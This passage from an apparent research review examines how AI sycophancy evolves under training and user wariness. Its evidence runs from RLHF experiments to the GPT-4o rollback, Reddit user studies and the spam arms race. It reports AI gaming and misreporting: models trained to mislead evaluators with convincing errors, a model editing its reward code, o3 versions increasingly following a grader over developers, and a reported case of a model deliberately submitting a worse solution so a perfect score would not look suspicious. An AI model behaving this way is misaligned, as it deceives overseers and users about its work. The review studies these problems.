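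The team then recruited 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each argument or ten minutes for each program. They earned more when they were right and didn't know which answers came from the trained model. The table compares their judgments of the model's answers before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
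|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, careful judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the higher approval came mostly from more convincing mistakes. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the case, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes per passage for both models, and spent slightly more time and ran more tests on programs from the trained model.

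The researchers also trained models on whether their answers were correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. This comparison suggests that the cause was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

The changes in the model's mistakes are the most relevant finding for flattery. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, and evaluators noticed. After training, it defended wrong answers with consistent arguments and with cherry-picked quotations or plausible invented statistics. In the programming task, evaluators often looked first for code that would fail on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer errors of that kind. Its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one.

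The evaluators' habits were in effect a form of wariness. Evaluators caught some kinds of error and missed others, and training shifted the errors toward the kinds they missed. This didn't require anyone to become more suspicious, only that evaluators kept missing the same kinds of error.

Some details limit how far the result extends. The evaluators had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which hardly anyone can do. Guessing between two answers would produce a 50% error rate, so the evaluators were only a little better than chance even before RLHF. After the model was trained on the careful judgments, they were worse than chance. People with more time might have been misled less often, but someone clicking thumbs-up on a chat answer may take only a few seconds.

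Wen and colleagues mention that they did not test evaluators of differing ability and that they asked only whether an answer was right or wrong. They also reweighted the data behind their statistics for the passages and programs, because they had earlier studied a different set of questions. The size of the increases is therefore less certain than their direction, which was the same in every comparison.

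The trained model's incorrect programs were more tangled and harder to read, which made evaluators rely on their own tests. This finding doesn't fit the idea that rewards favour whatever misleads people, because the reward came from an automatic check that didn't measure readability. Tangled code must have become more common for some other reason, perhaps because it tended to appear in programs that passed the two simple tests.

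### Traits that spread without a reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how this can happen, with an equation that the biologist George Price developed to describe evolution. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as leaving out bad news, and let w be the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. In its simplest form, the equation is:

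change in the average of s = Cov(w, s) / average of w

The covariance Cov(w, s) is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait causes the gain. In one simulation, rewards depended only on an answer's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The researchers varied the strength of the correlation and how common the trait was at first, and the equation closely tracked how the trait spread over repeated updates.

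Flattering omissions could spread even if no user rewarded them. If the answers people find clearest tend to be short, and short answers tend to leave out the weakest part of a café plan, such as its forecasts, then training on clarity will make the model mention forecasts less often. Users who had learned to penalise every compliment would not affect this.

The equation also explains why training can't increase a trait that no answer shows, because such a trait has no covariance with anything. The starting rate matters too. Suppose again that each round of training multiplies the odds of some subtle tactic by 2.7. A tactic found in 1% of answers would reach 59% after five rounds. One found in 0.01% of answers would reach only 1.4% by then and pass 50% in the tenth round. A developer who sampled 1,000 answers per round would usually see no example of the rarer tactic in the first round, so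 training would have nothing to reinforce.

If open praise stopped earning reward, models would probably already be producing the most common kinds of implicit sycophancy often enough for training to reinforce them. Even after preference tuning, OLMo 3 accepted the writer's framing in most of its answers about Reddit quarrels. More elaborate tactics, such as token disagreement, may be rarer at first and take longer to spread.

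### From flattery to pursuing the score

In the experiments so far, training reinforced particular tactics, but a model might instead learn something more general, such as working out what its judge rewards and providing it. Carson Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether training on flattery could lead to more serious ways of gaming a reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating. In the first, it earned reward by agreeing with the user's politics, and in a later one by marking unfinished checklist items as complete. In the final test, the model could access the code that calculated its reward, and it edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). Training the model not to game the early tasks made such tampering less common but didn't eliminate it.

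Williams et al. and Wen et al. both note that Denison's team designed these tasks to lead the model toward worse behaviour. The experiment shows that agreeing with users and tampering with a reward can be connected, but not that ordinary training on approval would connect them or make flattery subtler.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a general tendency of this kind in a leading company's model. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards, where a grader is any automated process that scores answers. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

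Researchers have measured how much a model follows its grader by changing what the model believes. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then get the same task, and the difference in their behaviour shows how much they follow the grader. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. OpenAI has reported that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

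The team applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if they had described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

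A second set of tests used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. Later versions changed comparatively little in how they handled conflicts between two other authorities. This makes it less likely that they had simply become better at following any preference they had read about.

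If assistants had a similar tendency in ordinary conversation, users' wariness could affect them without going through the ratings. Developers train new models on text that includes news articles and forum posts complaining about flattery. A model that adjusted to descriptions of its judges in that text might use fewer compliments before anyone marked one down. However, it would only have learned which kinds of flattery people complain about, and they rarely complain about omissions they haven't noticed.

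Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against a bad behaviour may change only what the model believes the grader rewards in that setting, leaving the underlying tendency in place. They cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Token disagreement would work similarly in a conversation, because a small, visible imperfection makes the whole answer more believable. The case involved a task with an answer key and no flattery, so it shows only that a model can produce this kind of reasoning.

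The o3 results are only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because the run trained the model to solve tasks, not to please people, and the tests involved code. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason explicitly about graders in tasks like these but rely on simple habits that satisfy users in ordinary chat. An assistant with such habits could still become subtler through training, as the booking model did, but it wouldn't adjust to a new kind of user until training on new ratings had changed those habits.

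*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on OLMo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single open model, which had probably received far less reinforcement learning than o3. The two results are compatible if reward-seeking emerges only in more capable models or after longer training, but this still needs testing.

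In theory, a model's tendency to seek reward should depend on how varied its training is. A habit such as complimenting business plans earns rewards on only one kind of request, whereas working out what the judge likes earns them on nearly all. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out rarer, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the method on several training set-ups and models. It argues that such measurements give researchers a common way to test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

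Assistants receive ratings on requests as varied as love letters and tax questions. If varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, this range should favour a general skill of pleasing the person who asks over any fixed style of praise. That skill would include recognising who dislikes compliments, so it could lead to targeting even if no one trained the model to do it. Neither piece of theory deals with sycophancy directly. Researchers could test the idea by training similar models on approval, some with a narrow set of requests and others with a broad one.

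### Raters who stay the same

None of these experiments included raters who learned from having been misled. The simulated users applied the same standards in every round, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged only the finished models, so what they learned could not affect the training. In the booking experiment, a less obvious tactic became more common once an obvious one was no longer rewarded, but a fixed filter caused that shift. Wen and colleagues found that mistakes became harder for real people to spot under constant training pressure, without flattery. So far, there is evidence only that a general strategy of pleasing the judge is possible.

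What users learn would probably push the booking model in the same direction as the filter did, at least at first. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket discovers the lie and will distrust the next confirmation. But someone who stays at home because of a remark about the weather doesn't notice the tactic, and may even be grateful for the advice. Users therefore learn about the obvious tactic much faster than the subtle one.

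Over a longer period, users could also learn to recognise tactics that the filter would keep missing. GPT-4o-mini would have let through the thousandth remark about the weather as readily as the first, but real users compare notes. If enough of them found that the assistant kept talking them out of trips, they would come to recognise the remark and it would lose its effect. An experiment could include this by letting simulated users share their discoveries between rounds, and by varying how long they take to discover each tactic. The model would then have to keep finding new tactics faster than its users recognised the old ones, or else report the error.

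## What deployed assistants and their users have done since 2025

Real users shared their experiences in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They immediately complained about its flattery, and within two days of the full release OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Users' wariness led to the withdrawal through public complaints. Ratings played little part, and those OpenAI collected before the release had been good.

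### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

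This can happen without any change in users' tastes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off an answer for calling a weak café plan "brilliant", while thumbs ratings add 0.5. If thumbs ratings count for a tenth of the total, the compliment lowers the answer's score by 0.22 points. Once they count for more than 37.5%, it raises the score. OpenAI's account gives no actual weights and doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. Employees put it more bluntly to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, saying that training had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked.

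OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. The company then ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users a new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of a handful of candidates, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

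User approval therefore influenced the result twice, through the thumbs signal in training and again when OpenAI chose among the trained candidates. That choice resembles best-of-N sampling, but among whole models instead of answers. A company that never trained on thumbs-up ratings could still select for flattery this way if flattery brought users back.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account. It says some expert testers felt the model was "slightly" off but worried more about tone and style, and that hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company trusted the favourable numbers over its testers.

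### Complaints without a fall in ratings

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

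The people in the A/B tests had liked the same model. A few especially annoyed users make little difference to an average rating, but they can complain loudly in public, and a screenshot lets thousands of others recognise a pattern they might have missed in their own chats. OpenAI looked at user feedback over that weekend, so worsening ratings may have contributed to its decision to change the instructions and swap the model. But it did both without waiting to retrain on new ratings.

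The earliest warning came in March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of emails from users who weren't wary of ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Someone in that position may return every day and rate the assistant highly, so the harm would not show up in ratings or usage figures.

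The rollback also left much of the flattery in place. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, partly to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that GG was itself one of the recent updates that Altman blamed for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The outcry led OpenAI to replace the most blatant version with a milder one. This is a small example of how public complaint can make flattery less obvious without making an assistant honest, although here OpenAI restored an old model rather than training a subtler one.

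OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That may help if users tire of flattery. But people in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues continued to prefer the sycophantic chatbot, so optimizing for long-term satisfaction could reward flattery too. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and hold back a model over its behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, which are measures that depend less on users' tastes. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that small fixes would be enough and thought a full solution would need deeper changes in how developers train models.

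### The reaction to GPT-5

Three months later users complained about the opposite problem. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated people less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had also made it less effusive and had it use fewer emoji. Many users found it cold, and some said they had lost a friend. On 8 August OpenAI said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that it would watch their usage when deciding how long to offer it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

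It is hard to tell how much of this anger was a demand for flattery. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) lists complaints about short answers, slow responses and tighter prompt limits. OpenAI said that a fault in the system that chose between versions had also made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" for part of its launch day. Some people had also grown attached to GPT-4o and might have grieved over any replacement, however warm. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small ethnographic study, describes users fighting to keep relationships that had become meaningful to them.

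Whatever its causes, the reaction pushed OpenAI toward a warmer assistant. By mid-October, Altman was saying that the company had dealt with the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again. The same month, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a memo with goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had promised in May to hold back models even when their metrics looked good, but by October it was under pressure from poor metrics.

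In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and said that feedback from the model's admirers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because users had to select it themselves and it had been restored only for paying customers. Still, a small group seems to have influenced the assistant everyone used. The retirement caused another backlash, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes partly to the newer model's comparatively cold personality.

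### Letting users choose the tone

OpenAI's longer-term answer was to let ChatGPT users pick a style, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji. This could spare wary users the compliments while keeping them for people who enjoy them.

It could also change what ratings reward. In the earlier payoff example, open flattery gained 0.70 points with trusting users and lost 0.50 with wary ones. If half of all users are wary and everyone shares one assistant, flattery gains only 0.10 points on average. If all the wary users switched to "candid" and the developer trained each style on its own users' ratings, flattery in the friendly style would gain 0.70 points, because the people who used to mark it down would no longer rate it. OpenAI hasn't said that it trains its styles separately, and real users wouldn't sort themselves so neatly.

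The labels also describe tone, which is only part of sycophancy. Someone who chooses "friendly" may want a kind voice and still want to hear that the café forecast is hopeless, while a user who chooses "candid" may get a brisk review that doesn't mention the forecast. The omission would probably mislead the second user more, because they asked for candour and seemed to get it.

### What Reddit users noticed

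Kazi Noshin and colleagues, in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people deal with sycophancy outside the laboratory. They searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit community with 11.2 million members, for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, written by 54,014 people from July to December 2025. The table lists the main ways these users detected sycophancy. The last column is an inference about which forms of it each method could expose.

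| Method | What users described | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting stock phrases | Openings such as "Perfect" and closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." | Open praise and eagerness to please |
| Planting a flaw | A startup founder submitted weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all | Silence about faults |
| Posing as someone else | Users presented themselves as a different person to see how ChatGPT responded | Answers that depend on who is asking |
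| Rewording a question | ChatGPT reversed its answer when the framing changed | Slanted framing and evidence |
| Comparing sources | Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised | Both praise and omissions |

Some users can therefore catch implicit sycophancy, so the low chance of noticing it in the payoff example may not be fixed. The café owner could enter an obviously impossible forecast and see whether the assistant objects. But every method that could reveal an omission takes effort, and people are unlikely to try one unless they are already suspicious.

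Users' comparisons over time can also mislead them. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become overly agreeable. But OpenAI released an update in April that it withdrew because it flattered users. The user may have meant the version restored at the end of that month, but Altman had called that one sycophantic too.

### Why few of these reactions reach training

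Many users changed how they used ChatGPT after noticing that it flattered them. They wrote standing instructions telling it to challenge their reasoning, asked questions that gave no hint of the answer they wanted, or asked what they had overlooked. One reported that instructions beginning with "Be" worked better than those beginning with "You are". Others skipped over the compliments in its replies, which one user did automatically. Some moved to rivals such as Grok, and some stopped discussing anything personal with AI.

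Most of these responses would weaken the feedback from users to training. Users whose instructions suppress the compliments have none left to mark down, and those who skip over them may still give a thumbs-up for the rest of the answer. Users who leave stop rating, and although the company may notice their departure in its usage figures, it can't tell from those figures why they left. Some wary users may click thumbs-down without mentioning it on Reddit, but if most don't click it, their ratings could look much like those of contented users.

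Some posters, including people dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem, valued the affirmation. Several said ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis. One compared it to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended. A poster who said they worked in mental wellness argued that GPT-4o not only told people they were wonderful but also acknowledged how hard it had been for them to seek help. But one user who had been sure of a project's success lost all motivation to continue after learning that the assistant was inclined to please.

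Noshin and colleagues used word lists to estimate how common these themes were. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, 10.0% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour, and 8.0% concerned prompts or instructions for reducing it. These figures can't show how the public is divided, because Reddit posters choose to post, usually when something has annoyed or moved them, and the search terms selected conversations about flattery. The period also included the dispute over GPT-5, which probably led many of GPT-4o's defenders to post. Counting emotional words is also a crude measure of what people think. The study is much better evidence of what users can notice than of how many notice it.

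### Removing the phrases people recognise

OpenAI later targeted some of the habits that annoyed these users. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a 16 March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style" phrasing, such as sentences that begin "If you want…". These resemble the closing offers that Reddit users had picked out as people-pleasing. The notes don't connect the change to Reddit, but it fits the expectation that easily recognised tactics disappear first.

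Two weeks earlier, an update that OpenAI said "directly reflects user feedback" had reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends. Many caveats are padding that readers reasonably dislike, but a warning about the café forecast is also a caveat, and an owner who loves the plan may well find it unnecessary. If training relies on users to identify unnecessary caveats, it may remove some that they needed. OpenAI didn't specify in the release notes whether the feedback came from ratings, written complaints or something else, so this remains a risk rather than an observed effect.

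OpenAI has also gone back and forth on tone. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later it made the same model "more measured and grounded". These frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to attribute any change in an assistant's behaviour to users' ratings. OpenAI has also addressed less visible forms of sycophancy. In August 2026 it revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to clarify how they should handle false or unsupported premises, such as an unquestioned revenue forecast. The Model Spec states only what OpenAI intends, so tests are needed to show whether its models comply.

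### Less open praise, but still on the user's side

Companies' measurements of sycophancy differ from independent ones, and this mismatch is the closest thing to evidence that flattery has changed form. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 14.5 for sycophancy and the main version of GPT-5 scored 5.2, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. Early measurements on real traffic, listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, showed sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Yet Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the benchmark for advice.

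An independent test of long conversations supports the claim that GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with simulated users and graded each reply for overt praise and similar behaviour on a scale up to 3. In the ChatGPT app, the average fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also pushed back more, but it still showed nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn and was more likely to flatter than to push back.

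Later results on ELEPHANT show how much sycophancy remained. Klem and Peters tested four assistants both in their public apps and through their APIs, which developers use to send requests directly to a model. Testing the apps matters because 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs, according to a review they cite. The researchers used 1,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault, and 1,000 quarrels told from both sides. The table gives the share of results that counted as sycophantic, pooled over ELEPHANT's four measures.

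| Assistant | Through the API | In the public app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The gap between ChatGPT's app and its API came mainly from less obvious forms of sycophancy. The app accepted the writer's framing 29.9 percentage points more often than the API did, and told both sides of a quarrel that they were not at fault 24.2 points more often. It also avoided giving clear guidance more often. The two validated writers' feelings about equally often, possibly because validation was already common in both. DeepSeek's app sided with both parties 43.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% for its API.

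Ratings may not be the cause of these gaps. A company can give its app extra instructions, such as telling it to be warm, without retraining the model. Klem and Peters suspect something of this kind but couldn't identify which feature was responsible. If they are right, wary users' ratings would not change part of what the public experiences as sycophancy until the company rewrote the instructions.

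### Three explanations for the mismatch

Most of the difference in levels probably comes from different measures. ELEPHANT would mark an answer sycophantic on three counts if it comforted the user, hinted at a fault and accepted the user's account of events. A test for excessive flattery might pass the same answer if it contained no undeserved praise. Some of ELEPHANT's marks are also debatable, since comfort and tact are often appropriate, and the rates in the table don't subtract how often people respond the same way. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the human rate, the 11 models they tested still protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than people did. In 48% of cases, the models also told both parties to a moral conflict that they were not wrong.

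Small details of a test can also decide which of two models looks more sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined SycEval, the benchmark in which users dispute factual answers, and found that the position of a formatting instruction changed how often models gave in. Results can also depend on when a model is tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* retested GPT-5 through the API less than two months after an earlier group and found a complete reversal in the model's behaviour.

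Companies may also have reduced mainly the forms of sycophancy they were measuring. Open flattery had embarrassed OpenAI, so the company would naturally have tested for it first. The pattern also appears at Anthropic. An online assessment of company claims, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), records Anthropic's report that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, yet the later Sonnet 4.6 was still sycophantic in 63.8% of the app results above. Selective reduction would fit the fall in open praise and requires no feedback loop. Some improvements may be broader. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, sided with both parties less often.

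The third possible explanation is that users' feedback pushed flattery into subtler forms. If so, implicit sycophancy should have risen as open praise fell, on the same prompts and the same measure. High ELEPHANT scores after GPT-5's release show only that implicit sycophancy persisted, and Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 models found no clear sign that one replaced the other. The first two explanations are enough to account for the mismatch, and the third has no direct support yet. Such a shift would be easy to miss, though, because companies publish sycophancy scores but not how their users' ratings of open and implicit flattery have changed.

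### Memory and the means to target users

Memory could make it much easier than it was in 2025 for assistants to target wary users, because these users often reveal their wariness. They write "challenge my faulty reasoning" in their standing instructions, choose the candid style, or complain about compliments in a chat that the assistant can later recall. Altman has described memory as the critical feature for making ChatGPT personal, according to Asianet Newsable, and said that OpenAI's next model would adapt to individual users.

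Adapting to a stated wish isn't necessarily sycophancy, and a user who asks for blunt criticism should get it. But if an assistant raises the forecast with the café owner who demands criticism and not with one who never thought to ask, it is honest only with people who were already on their guard. Those people would also stop complaining, which would remove the pressure that worked in April 2025. A screenshot of a flattering answer embarrasses a company less when other people try the same question and get a sensible answer.

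The evidence on memory is thin so far. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) measures the effect by taking questions that a model answers correctly with no history and counting how often the model switches to the answer that the user's history favours. It tests both the full chat history and the notes that three commercial or open memory systems extract from it. Researchers could use the same design to look for targeting. They could give one set of invented users a history of enjoying compliments and another a history of objecting to them, then have both sets ask the model for advice on the same flawed plan.

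## Spam and phishing, where senders adapt to filters and wary recipients

The record of people rejecting messages and senders revising them is much longer for email than for chatbots. Spam is unwanted bulk email, usually advertising. Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful files. Software did most of the rejecting in the spam record, while the best phishing trials measured how people responded. Comparing spam with phishing therefore helps separate the effects of filters from those of human suspicion.

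### A game between filter and sender

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game, an early case of what researchers later called strategic classification. Their filter learned from examples how much more common each word was in spam than in legitimate email, and blocked a message if its words together gave enough evidence of spam. The spammer knew how the filter worked and looked for the cheapest changes that would get a message through, but left the message alone if those changes cost more than getting through was worth. The spammer also would not change a message so much that it no longer sold the product.

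The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form, but all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. An "adversary-aware" filter, which worked out how the spammer would alter messages and corrected for it, missed only 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed fewer messages (408), but the adversary-aware filter missed more (164).

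The adversary-aware filter had an unrealistic advantage because it knew the spammer's costs and aims. Each side had also moved only once. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, the filter's performance never settled but alternated between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round appeared in so much spam that the next filter treated them as suspicious. The spammer then stopped using them, so later filters no longer associated them with spam, and they became useful again.

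The assistant in the earlier flattery example similarly alternated between open and implicit flattery. Both cycles depend on forgetting, which happened here because each new spam filter learned only from the latest round of messages. People who remembered an old trick would be harder to fool with it again.

### Which spam techniques disappeared

Real spam followed a less regular pattern. For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six versions of the free filter SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009. Each version had hundreds of rules for recognising features of spam.

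The new rules in each version generally became less effective after its release, except those in the latest version, which was probably too recent for spammers to have adapted to it. The January 2007 version, the best of the six, recognised more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. The table shows how common four features were before and after SpamAssassin began checking for them.

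| Feature | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capital letters | 13% | 1% |
| Web formatting only, with no plain-text version | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |

The first two nearly disappeared, the third became less common, and the last spread even though filters could detect it. Calton Pu and Steve Webb had found similar variety in 2006, when they followed 495 SpamAssassin tests over time. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 48% of the features that these tests detected fell to zero or nearly zero, 13% remained common until the end of the study, and 39% fluctuated or followed a mixed pattern.

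Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages and classed 51% of features as extinct, 31% as coexisting and 18% as mixed. These figures are hard to compare with Pu and Webb's because Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Their method could also class a feature as extinct when it had hardly ever appeared. The safest conclusion is that many techniques disappeared but a substantial minority persisted.

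Filters weren't necessarily the cause each time a spam technique disappeared. One way of using web formatting to disguise text became less common from the end of 2003, and Pu and Webb thought filters had driven it out. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin added rules against the technique in 2004, which they took as support for that explanation. But the decline had already begun by then, so other filters may have acted sooner, or spammers may have had another reason to drop it.

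Obvious spam survived partly because many different people were sending it. Some adopted new techniques early, while others kept using old software or still believed old techniques worked. Guerra and colleagues classed 41% of the messages as "classical" spam, which most versions of the filter recognised easily, and it still made up about a fifth of spam in 2010.

Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers also went back to an earlier tactic after noticing that newer filters had stopped checking for it. Each new version of SpamAssassin dropped rules that seemed outdated, and the 2009 version removed 253 while adding 92. By 2010, a growing share of spam was easier to recognise with the 2007 version than with the newer one. An AI developer who stopped testing assistants for open praise once it became rare could miss its return in the same way.

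Spam still accounted for up to 80% of all attempts to send email, according to an estimate cited by Irwin and Friedman. A count of extinct techniques measures how much spammers changed their messages, but it doesn't show whether they sent fewer.

### Filters act before people do

The spam record contains little evidence about wary readers. The messages Guerra and colleagues studied came from spam traps, addresses that exist only to collect spam. Spammers also have to get past filters before any reader can be suspicious, so spam would have changed in response to filters even if readers never believed the messages.

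Human judgment did enter the process through the data that trained the filters. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received as spam or legitimate. This resembles training an assistant on users' ratings, but Hotmail asked people to identify unwanted messages, whereas a thumbs-up button records whether they liked an answer. Someone who recognises a compliment as flattery may still like it, and only a question like Hotmail's would record that they recognised it.

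Many people became less trusting of email in general. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* cites a Pew Internet study in which 55% of people had lost trust in email because of spam and 19% had reduced their use of it. Such distrust also affects honest senders, and it gives spammers little reason to change any particular tactic. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a similar general distrust of AI left the advantage of flattery intact.

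### Teaching people to be suspicious

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails to make them warier. Anyone who clicks on a link learns at once that the email was a test and sees advice on spotting phishing. This is much clearer feedback than an assistant's users get when a flattering answer misleads them.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested this training at a large company for 15 months. The company sent each of 14,733 employees eight simulated phishing emails written by human experts. Employees in a randomly chosen half who fell for one, for example by entering a password, saw a training page that they could read or ignore. The other half got no training.

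The half with access to training clicked more often, with 3,593 clicks (about 6.1% of the emails they received) compared with 3,087 (5.2%). They also took dangerous actions, such as submitting passwords, more often (2,730 times compared with 2,155). Lain and colleagues mention a false sense of security as one possible reason, since employees may have come to think that the company's IT department would protect them. They also stress that the result applies only to this way of delivering voluntary training.

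A larger trial, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), sent eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing to 19,789 employees of a healthcare organisation in California. Four groups got different kinds of training if they clicked, and a control group saw only an error page. Training had a small benefit, with an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. How recently people had completed the organisation's compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

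The email's topic mattered far more than training. For six of the ten emails, the table gives the share of people who clicked, using a simple average of the four trained groups.

| Topic of the email | No training | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
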